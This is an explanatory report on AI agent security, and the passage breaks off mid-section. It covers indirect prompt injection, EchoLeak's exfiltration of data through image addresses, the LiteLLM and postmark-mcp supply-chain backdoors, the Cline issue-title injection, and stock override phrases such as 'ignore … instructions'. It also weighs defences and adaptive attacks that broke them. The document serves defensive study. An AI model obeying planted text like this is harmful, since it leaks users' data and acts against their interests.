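# Can the security and privacy problems of AI agents be solved before agents become mainstream, and what would count as progress?

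## What can go wrong when an AI system acts on someone's behalf?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A chatbot can suggest a flight, but an agent can also look it up, fill in the passenger's details and pay for it. People use agents to write and run code, sort mail, search the web and update business records. An agent needs some of its user's data and authority to do this, and it usually has to read text written by strangers. Most of the trouble comes from this combination of access and untrusted text. A stranger's text can redirect the agent, or private data can end up with the wrong people. The agent can also make mistakes on its own.

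Whether engineers can remove these faults, or only make them rarer, depends a good deal on how an agent works.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks a mail assistant to find the messages about Thursday's planning meeting and tell the organiser whether the user can come. The language model cannot open a mailbox or a calendar. It takes in text and produces more text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a mail assistant would go through much the same ones:

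1. The harness assembles a prompt: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (search mail, read calendar, send mail) and the user's request.
2. Software turns the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then produces new tokens, one after another.
3. Those tokens form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside the model, such as searching the mailbox for "planning meeting".
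4. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result (here, the text of three emails) to the prompt, and sends the whole thing to the model again.
5. The loop continues, through the calendar and the reply to the organiser, until the model writes a message for the user instead of another tool call.

The appending matters for security because each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous one, as Bolin explains. By the time the assistant writes to the organiser, its prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's request, a page of the calendar and three emails, any of which could have been written by anybody who knows the user's address. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes one request. When the prompt nears the model's length limit, the Codex harness replaces it with a condensed version, which may well still include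 a stranger's sentence.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness does label the parts of an agent's input. Codex, for example, gives every item in its initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest priority to lowest) that indicates how much weight the item should carry. But these labels are only more tokens in the same sequence. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast conventional programs, which have separate interfaces for different kinds of input, with agents, which hold everything in one context with text separators between the parts. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that there is no data or instruction inside the model and "there is only ever 'next token'".

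*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why role tags, which mark who is speaking, work so poorly. In ordinary training data, tags and writing style always go together. Text inside the user's tags looks like questions, and text inside the tags for the model's own reasoning looks like analysis. The paper separated the two by wrapping identical passages of plain web text in each of five role tags and using them to build probes, which measure from a model's internal states who it registers as speaking. Since the passages were identical, the probes could only have learned the tags. When the paper then examined text whose style and tag disagreed, the model's internal states followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's registered as a user's. The text's position in the prompt, or a bare statement about who was speaking, could also mislead the model. If this holds across models,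 clearer tags alone will not help very much.

Prompt injection attacks exploit this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read while working for someone else. According to Microsoft (2025), these instructions can arrive in web pages, emails, shared documents, and the results of tool calls, as well as in images and audio if the model accepts them. The attacker can hide the text, for instance by using white letters on a white page, but an ordinary text file also works. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV to make a recruiter's screening system approve the application.

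Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, which means coaxing a model into saying things its vendor forbids. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who think of prompt injection as a way to embarrass the vendor will conclude that it isn't their problem. But the victim of an indirect prompt injection is a user who made an ordinary request.

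### An old failure in a worse form

Security engineers had a name for this kind of failure, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write files in its own home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users who asked for debugging output could name the file that should receive it, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether it was using its own authority or the user's.

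A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate, explicit permission for each file, so that users could pass along only the permissions they held. A mail assistant is also a deputy, with authority over its user's whole mailbox, but David C doubts that Hardy's remedy carries over to the model itself. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they take instructions in free-form language and nothing inside them reliably sorts those instructions by who sent them. He thinks developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and avoid using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

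The harm a confused agent can do depends on what it has access to. Willison's rule of thumb for data theft, the "lethal trifecta", is that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address can send information out. The mail assistant in the example meets all three conditions as soon as its user turns it on.

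The trifecta is a rule about theft, but agents can also cause other kinds of harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security standards body OWASP, told a 2026 conference that attacks already work with only two of the three properties present. Microsoft counts unintended actions as a separate kind of damage. For example, a hijacked agent might run the attacker's commands, or send phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's account. If an agent can delete files, a planted instruction can do harm even when the agent has no way to send data out.

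### What the attacker can and cannot do

Claims about defences mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes the threat model that has become standard. The attacker controls the content of at least one source the agent reads, knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep revising the attack. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) or the software that enforces rules on its actions. The defender wants to protect both the agent's actions and the data it can reach.

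Under this threat model, the developer's instructions and whatever the user types are trusted, while web pages, files, emails, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents are not. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that a user who copies a paragraph from a website into the chat gives a stranger's text the same trust as the user's own request. Wang and colleagues add a partly trusted category for the model's training data and the document stores that an agent searches, because some attackers poison those instead.

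The threat model also leaves out attackers who get into the harness. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes one such case, a backdoored release of LiteLLM, which dozens of agent frameworks use to connect to their language models. Security specialists know this kind of attack from ordinary software, and a defence against planted text doesn't stop it.

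### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's files and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, privately told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak those files and messages. The flaw became public on 11 June 2025 under the name EchoLeak and the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

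The attack began with an email from outside the organisation, which anyone could have sent. The researchers worded its instructions as though for a human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions did not block it. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search added it to the prompt alongside internal material. The researchers had arranged the email to match many common office topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

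Copilot could reach the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. An attacker could steal anything in the prompt, including the earlier conversation.

Copilot could not send email, but data could still leave through the answer on the employee's screen. The planted instructions made the model include an image whose web address contained the stolen data. Browsers request images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to deliver the data. Microsoft used a filter to remove outside links from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. Microsoft also had a browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

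The attack was "zero-click" in that the employee did not have to click on anything or be tricked, but the employee did have to use Copilot, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume in their academic case study, *EchoLeak*. Their claim that EchoLeak was the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system looks too broad. On the day of disclosure, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and his list goes back to ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was new in how little the victim had to do and how few limits there were on the data it could take. Nobody is known to have used it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and, as Ravia reports, confirmed that no customers had been affected.

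Microsoft says its general policy is to design systems so that a successful injection does no harm, partly by blocking the routes by which data escapes. A researcher who found a later Copilot flaw argues in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* that, of the three ingredients, the outbound channel is the only one on which anyone can realistically enforce limits. Blocking that channel does not stop the model from obeying instructions in an email, and Microsoft calls indirect injection an inherent risk of the way these models work.

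### Three problems, and three meanings of "solved"

EchoLeak was an attack that caused a loss of privacy, but the meeting example shows that attacks and privacy losses are separate problems.

In a security failure, an attacker steers the agent. For example, an outsider's email might get the assistant to forward confidential files. In a privacy failure, data flows where it should not, with or without an attacker. The assistant might see a hospital appointment on the user's calendar and tell a meeting organiser that the user cannot come because of it. The organiser is the right recipient and the statement is true, but the user would never have shared it. In a reliability failure, the agent makes an error on its own, such as misreading the date and declining a meeting that the user could have attended.

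Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A rule against sending email to unknown addresses would block some thefts, but it would not help the patient or prevent the missed meeting.

"Solved" is just as slippery, and people who disagree about whether agents can be made safe are often using different standards. The word can mean any of the following:

- **Eliminated.** The class of failure cannot occur. For EchoLeak this would mean that no wording in an outside email could redirect Copilot, which is a far larger claim than that one particular email no longer works.
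- **Bounded.** The failure can still occur, but something outside the model limits the damage. Copilot might follow the planted instruction and find that no route carries data out. A spending cap does the same job for an agent that shops badly.
- **Less frequent.** The failure happens in fewer cases, with no guarantee about the next one. Better training and better filters belong here.

Microsoft makes a related distinction between deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic ones, which only lower its chances of success. A deterministic guarantee covers only the attack it specifies. Blocking images and links prevents data from leaking through them, but not through the covert channels Microsoft also describes, in which an attacker learns a single bit from whether the agent called a tool.

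Meeting the weakest standard, a lower failure rate, protects users much more against accidents than against attackers. If an assistant misreads one date in a hundred and a new model cuts that to one in a thousand, users face about a tenth as many misread dates, because nobody is trying to trigger the errors. Attackers, however, search for inputs that make the system fail. Suppose a filter misses one hostile email in a hundred, and each miss is independent of the others. An attacker who sends a hundred such emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who learns from the failures should do better.

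## Are agents already mainstream, and what harm has been seen?

How much an attacker's persistence pays depends on how many agents there are to attack and what their owners let them do. Asking whether anyone can solve these problems "before agents become mainstream" also assumes that agents aren't mainstream yet, which is true on some definitions and doubtful on others. Three definitions are specific enough to check:

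1. A majority of large firms run agents in production, meaning in their real work and not only in trials.
2. Common consumer products come with an agent already switched on.
3. People routinely trust agents with money or credentials (passwords, keys and other secrets that open accounts) without approving each action.

### How far agents have spread

In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June about their organisations' use of AI. The survey comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% in 2025. Among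 respondents at smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

So most large firms were not yet scaling agents. But "scaling" is a stricter test than "in production", because a firm can use one agent for real work without expanding its use. Roughly another third of the large organisations were piloting agents or experimenting with them, and an agent in a pilot can still read a real mailbox. If the share scaling agents rises by another 13 points, it will pass half in the 2027 survey, but two surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

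The firms in that 40% have also spread their agents thinly. When McKinsey broke the answers down by function, such as IT, marketing or human resources, no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. A firm that counts as "scaling" may have agents in only one department.

Figures for AI use in general are much higher, but they are a poor guide to this kind of exposure. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI in at least one function, and chatbots were the tool they had scaled most widely, at 47%. A chatbot that has access only to what an employee types can give bad advice, but it can't forward the employee's emails.

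Agent adoption is further along among programmers than among most people. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large organisations were scaling coding agents, and OpenAI's Codex alone had more than 2 million weekly users by March 2026. Coding agents run commands on machines that often hold credentials for other systems.

The consumer test is harder to judge. Browsers that can click through websites and fill in forms for their users, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, arrived in 2025, but people have to choose to install them. Established browsers have added AI features too, but a feature that only summarises pages doesn't make a browser an agent. The second definition therefore doesn't seem to be met, although a vendor could change that with one update to a product people already have. The definition may also be too lenient as a warning line, because Copilot could not send email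 when researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and the attack would still have leaked company files.

McKinsey's adoption figures count organisations rather than permissions, so they can't show whether agents with access to money and credentials are mainstream. Individual cases show that some developers give agents this kind of authority without approving each step, but not how many do. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, treats OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, as a case of privileged access, the term security teams use for accounts with unusually wide powers.

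Cisco found in 2026 that only 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2026 report on agents cites an IBM figure that only 37% of organisations had a policy for detecting "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval. Cisco and IBM both sell security products and benefit when customers feel unprepared, so the exact percentages deserve some suspicion. The true share of firms with agents at work could well be higher than what firms tell McKinsey, because managers can't report agents that employees use without their knowledge.

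### What strangers have planted on the web

According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition lists published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports for nearly every category of risk. The five code repositories with the most security advisories were those of the workflow platform n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). OWASP links prompt injection to six of its top ten risk categories for agents.

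However, an advisory records a flaw that somebody found, not a loss. A project that invites researchers to look for flaws may publish more advisories than a less careful one. Looking directly for attackers' work helps show what they are doing.

Google researchers looked for prompt injection on the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. They first searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore … instructions" and "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results. Most matches from the phrase search were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain many examples of it.

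The real injections were mostly amateurish. Some were pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Others asked AI systems to recommend the site's business over its competitors, or to add context to summaries of the page. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that streams text forever. Google found a few attempts to steal data, which looked like experiments. It also found several sites with commands to delete the files on a visitor's machine, but thought these were unlikely to succeed. It did not see significant use of the data-theft techniques researchers published in 2025.

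Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published the percentage without the underlying counts, so the rise could be from a small base. The scan also counted attempts, not successes. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports Google's results alongside a study by Forcepoint, a security vendor. Like Google, Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but it saw the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

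Google acknowledges that Common Crawl leaves out most social media and that its own filter might miss unusual wording. The wording gap is larger than it sounds, because the EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI and a search for phrases like "if you are an AI" would have missed it. Common Crawl is a web archive, so it also doesn't contain people's email.

### The packages agents depend on

The best-documented losses around agents in this period involved ordinary malicious software. On 24 March 2026, somebody uploaded two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The company traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. LiteLLM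 later explained that it had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, and a compromised one ran with access to the keys for publishing new releases. LiteLLM did not report any prompt injection in the attack.

The scale is less clear. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes, whereas Help Net Security's summary of the OWASP report gives nearly 47,000 in three hours. PyPI runs the index, so its figures are probably the best to use. Even so, the number of downloads isn't the number of victims, because automated systems can install the same package repeatedly. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version available, which explains why the packages were downloaded so many times so quickly.

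There is also disagreement about who did it. In the OWASP account, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole LiteLLM's publishing key and uploaded the packages with no human direction after launch. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring and security software, attributes the attack to a campaign called TeamPCP that had already attacked several other software projects. PyPI's report mentions no autonomous attacker. The LiteLLM attack is not yet a confirmed case of one AI system stealing from others.

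At least one large customer, Mercor, confirmed harm. The startup, which recruits experts to help train AI models, acknowledged a major data breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said it was one of thousands of firms affected (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). A later entry in an incident database, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), gives figures of more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but an AI system wrote that summary and the figures need better support.

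The postmark-mcp case was smaller and closer to what agents do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such a tool. Somebody used the name of Postmark, an email company, to publish an MCP server for sending email. The first fifteen versions contained no malicious code, but the sixteenth added one line that blind-copied every email to the attacker. Postmark confirmed the theft and said it had nothing to do with the package.

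The security company Koi, which discovered the backdoor and sells a product that blocks such packages, estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those 300 belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and nobody has published a count of stolen emails.

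Again, no planted text was involved. The agent asked the tool to send an email to the right person, and the tool did so. The extra recipient was only in the tool's code, so neither better model training nor a check on the address the model supplied would have caught the theft.

### An injection that led somewhere

The clearest case of a prompt injection contributing to a real attack involved Cline, an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude sorted bug reports filed on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled the reports.

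Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the company's explanation of the flaw. An attacker could get Claude to run the attacker's code by putting instructions in the title of a bug report. The job that sorted bug reports had few permissions, but it shared temporary storage with another job that built Cline's nightly releases. The attacker could flood that storage until GitHub discarded the legitimate files, then replace them with tampered ones. The nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing keys. Rizwan concludes that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

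The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until he made it public on 9 February, when it removed the job within half an hour. It then tried to cancel the exposed keys but deleted the wrong one for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. When it checked the management page, the page showed no active keys. On 17 February somebody used the key that still worked to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a different agent.

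Rizwan describes the injection as something an attacker could have done, but *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attacker's first step to a particular GitHub issue with an injection in its title. The tampered version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a post from the blog grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads.

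Cline says that nobody lost any data and that OpenClaw is a legitimate program that poses no security risk. The second claim understates the risk, since the grith.ai post describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access, and these users hadn't asked for it. Whoever held the key could also have shipped credential-stealing malware like that in LiteLLM. Cline's defences did not limit the damage, which was small because of what the attacker chose to install.

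### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, first released in November 2025, is a free personal agent that people direct through messaging apps. Users can extend it with add-ons called skills, which gives criminals another way to attack them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported several malicious skills in June, including two that carried macOS infostealers, which are programs that collect passwords and similar secrets. Like postmark-mcp, these skills are malicious programs that users install by mistake. Their presence in a marketplace doesn't show how many people lost anything.

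ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the project's own post about an audit of OpenClaw by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: two of high severity, sixteen medium, six low and none critical. The developers say they have fixed everything that needed action. Two faults recurred: permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next, and the software checked one resource and then acted on a different one. Both resemble the problem with Hardy's compiler, which could not reliably tie an action to the authority behind it. Developers can use audits to find and fix faults like these in the harness, but the fixes don't stop the model from following a stranger's instructions.

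### Small losses, or losses nobody has noticed?

On one reading of this record, prompt injection has done far more damage in demonstrations than in real life. EchoLeak had no known victims. Google found pranks and experiments rather than organised theft. The attack on Cline succeeded, but its payload was harmless. People did lose secrets and email in the LiteLLM and postmark-mcp incidents, but neither needed prompt injection.

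Google plausibly suggests that this is because attackers weigh effort against reward, and injection used to be difficult while hijacked agents often failed to carry out the malicious task. A poisoned package, by contrast, can reach thousands of machines in an afternoon. But Google expects more capable agents to become more valuable targets and automation to make attacks easier. Its scan also ended in February 2026, before the McKinsey survey that recorded the latest growth in agents.

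The other reading is that injections cause losses that nobody detects or correctly explains. Malware in a public package is fairly easy to spot. Thirteen people reported the LiteLLM packages to PyPI, the first 79 minutes after the upload, and investigators could examine the files afterwards. A hijacked mail assistant may leave only a record of a tool call made with the user's own credentials, which looks much like the hundreds it makes on other days. The user sees a normal answer and has no reason to complain.

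Even when a victim notices an attack, the prompt injection behind it may go unrecognized. Cline's users would have seen an unwanted program published with a stolen key, which looks like an ordinary supply-chain attack. The link to prompt injection came out because Khan had already described the flaw and another researcher went back through the bug reports. A company with private logs, or no logs, might never have made the connection.

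Undetected losses can't be unlimited, because stolen money and passwords tend to cause trouble that people notice later. If criminals were running large campaigns through ordinary web pages, Google's scan should have found more of them, even with its gaps. The low count is fairly good evidence against mass attacks through the open web up to early 2026. It is much weaker evidence against a single well-written email to one employee's assistant, which none of these studies would have detected.

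## Can a model be taught to ignore planted instructions?

An email can hijack an assistant only if the model treats it as an instruction, so the obvious remedy is to teach the model to read a stranger's email without obeying it. Developers attempt this with training, prompting and filtering, known together as model-level defences. These defences have improved a great deal since 2025, at least in some companies' products. But nobody has found a way to guarantee that they work, and some researchers claim to have proved that such a guarantee is impossible.

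### Is prevention impossible?

English has no marker that separates instructions from other text, the way an equals sign marks a formula in a spreadsheet. "Please send the signed contract to Dana by Friday" is information if the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail, but a task if the user asked the agent to deal with whatever came in. Users often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, such as the installation steps in a software project's documentation. So a model can't ignore every command in the text it reads, and has to work out which ones serve the user's request.

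In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev and colleagues (2024) measured how well models distinguish instructions from the text they are meant to process. They added a small extra instruction to each task, chosen so that obeying it would leave a recognisable word in the answer. Sometimes they put it among the instructions and sometimes in the text. A model that kept the two apart would obey it only when it appeared among the instructions. None of the models they tested did so reliably. Better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models worse at their ordinary work.

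In an essay that Willison quoted in October 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan blame prompt injection on the lack of any mechanism for marking a token's privileges. Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), where he wrote that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". A reader replied that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might not have the problem.

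*LLM Censorship* (2023) summarises a theorem about jailbreaks: if a model has any chance of producing misaligned output, some prompt will make its expected output arbitrarily misaligned. But the theorem lets the attacker choose the whole prompt. Someone who plants an email controls only part of it, since the prompt also contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether some planted email must always work.

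Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove a result about injection itself. They define a security property called semantic-faithful control. It requires a model's control decisions, such as whether to call a tool or write to memory, to depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how someone encoded it. A request in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, should get the same treatment as the same request in plain English. Their argument has four steps:

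1. The model uses one table to turn tokens into vectors, so the word "write" gets the same starting vector whoever wrote it.
2. If the model's internal representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, no method can always tell from them which is which. When both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time.
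3. Attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the prompt, carries untrusted text into the computation that produces tool calls.
4. An attacker can encode the same meaning in endlessly many ways, and training covers only finitely many of them. Training therefore can't certify that the model will treat them all alike.

They conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee the property, but this conclusion is weaker than it sounds for three reasons. First, the overlap in step 2 is easy to prove for single tokens, but a model acts on representations that it computes after reading the role tags and the surrounding text. The paper assumes, rather than proves, that the overlap holds for those representations. The assumption is plausible, since internal states in the role-confusion experiments followed a text's style when style and tag disagreed. But those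 experiments tested existing models, and better training might change the result.

Second, the property doesn't match the danger very well. An agent that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it, and so would an agent that never called a tool. Third, the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that every model is vulnerable. Step 4 shows that nobody can certify a model by training it on examples, which is a good reason to distrust a vendor who claims to have done so.

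Pant and colleagues also list the designs their theorem doesn't cover, and the list supports Schneier's reader. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders connected only by a narrow interface. It could block attention from untrusted positions into the parts that decide on actions. Or the developer could have outside software make those decisions instead of the model, as system-level defences do.

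The paper compares injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code because both sit in the same memory. Engineers knew about that flaw in the 1970s and took roughly three decades to contain it with layered defences. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that injection may not be solved before agents become mainstream.

A second theorem is about wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) treat prompts as points in a connected space and give each a danger score, with safe prompts scoring below a threshold. They consider a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. At least one prompt exactly at the threshold has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because the wrapper leaves those safe prompts unchanged, it must leave the threshold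 prompt unchanged too, so it can't bring every prompt below the threshold. If danger also rises steeply enough near that prompt, a region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after rewriting.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. But the assumptions are narrow. They don't cover a filter that simply blocks suspicious emails, because blocking is a sudden jump, though such a filter may well block some harmless emails too. Bhatt and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out discrete classifiers, training, changes to the model's architecture or checks on its output. The result is mainly a reason for developers not to expect a perfect rewriting filter without trade-offs.

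Some researchers have tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu et al., 2024) adds a learned vector to each token to mark its priority. *ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by a fixed amount, so the model represents the word "write" differently in an email than in the user's request. Models trained this way separated instructions from data much better and were more resistant to standard injections.

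An attacker can't forge these marks by typing, because the harness decides which tokens get them. But the model can still follow instructions in marked data, because that data goes through the same attention as the real instructions and the model has to learn what the mark means. Such designs don't guarantee protection, but they weaken the case that injection is inevitable, so the impossibility claim is too strong as a statement about all possible models. For the models that companies sell today, it seems about right to say that nobody can promise they will ignore planted instructions.

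### How developers teach and protect models

One approach is to train a model to rank instructions by their source. In "The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on examples of conflicting instructions, so that it learned to prefer the developer over the user and the user over text from a tool. The role labels in Codex follow the same idea. To apply the hierarchy, the model still has to recognise where each instruction came from.

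Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. StruQ adds an injection to the material for a clean task and trains the model to take the same actions as on the clean task. SecAlign uses pairs of responses and trains the model to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that serves the attacker. With reinforcement learning, the agent tries the task itself and earns a reward only if it finishes the user's job without doing the attacker's.

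An agent that detects a planted instruction still has to finish the user's task. A chatbot can refuse a jailbreak because the person asking is the attacker, but when an agent finds an injection in an email, the user who asked for a summary of that email still needs one. If the agent stops whenever something looks suspicious, an attacker can't steal anything but can still keep the task from getting done.

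Anthropic also trains Claude with reinforcement learning. It plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to follow them, even when they sound urgent or official.

Developers soon run out of hand-written attacks, so they also train other models to invent new ones. OpenAI's automated attacker is called GPT-Red. Developers usually run the attacker against the agent in a sandbox, keep every injection that works, and train the agent on those. People still look for attacks too, and Anthropic says that human researchers consistently find creative ones better than automated systems do.

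Input classifiers are filters that work alongside the model. They scan incoming content before the agent acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injection. They have to detect instructions in any form the agent could interpret, including text in an image, another language or an unusual encoding. They can miss injections, as Microsoft's classifier did with the EchoLeak email.

Anthropic's Auto Mode combines two filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, and a separate classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. To succeed, an injection has to get past the probes, get the model to follow it and produce an action that the classifier allows. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because one examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions. That is a reasonable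 design goal, but a single attack could still get past both. For example, an instruction to send a normal-looking file to a normal-looking address might not trigger either filter.

The second classifier comes close to a system-level defence, since it can stop the agent whatever the model decides. But it relies on learned judgement about what looks dangerous rather than a fixed rule, so it can allow harmful actions and block safe ones. In an example Willison reported in August 2026, Auto Mode's classifier allowed an agent to start a malicious process, then blocked the cleanup command when Claude detected the compromise and tried to stop the process. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this wasn't a classic injection, because the model hadn't followed instructions from a website, but the case still shows how the filter can fail. The researcher who found the problem advises running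 unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access.

### Twelve broken defences

By 2025, researchers had published many defences with reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, as a real attacker would. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they report breaking twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them with attack success rates above 90%.

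They used fairly general methods (gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and people working by hand) and gave each enough time and computing power to find a weakness. The twelve defences, among them StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, included special prompts, adversarial training and input filters, so the failure was not limited to one approach.

This result changed what counts as evidence that a defence works. A defence that stops last year's attacks may have learned what those attacks look like, and a new attack will look different. Anthropic now cites Nasr and colleagues in its system cards as a reason not to rely on fixed benchmarks. The twelve defences may still be useful against lazy attackers, who probably account for most of the injections on the public web. The result is also weak evidence about models trained since then on stronger attacks, which need their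 own tests.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

He and colleagues found that collecting far more attacks to overcome the limits of fixed ones can give disappointing results. In work published in November 2026, they ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model called Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

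They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attacks not used in training. They scored each copy by its hijack rate under the attack that worked best against it. The copy trained on the larger collection, which included the additional successful attacks, was easier to hijack, with a rate of 47.5% compared with 27.5% for the other.

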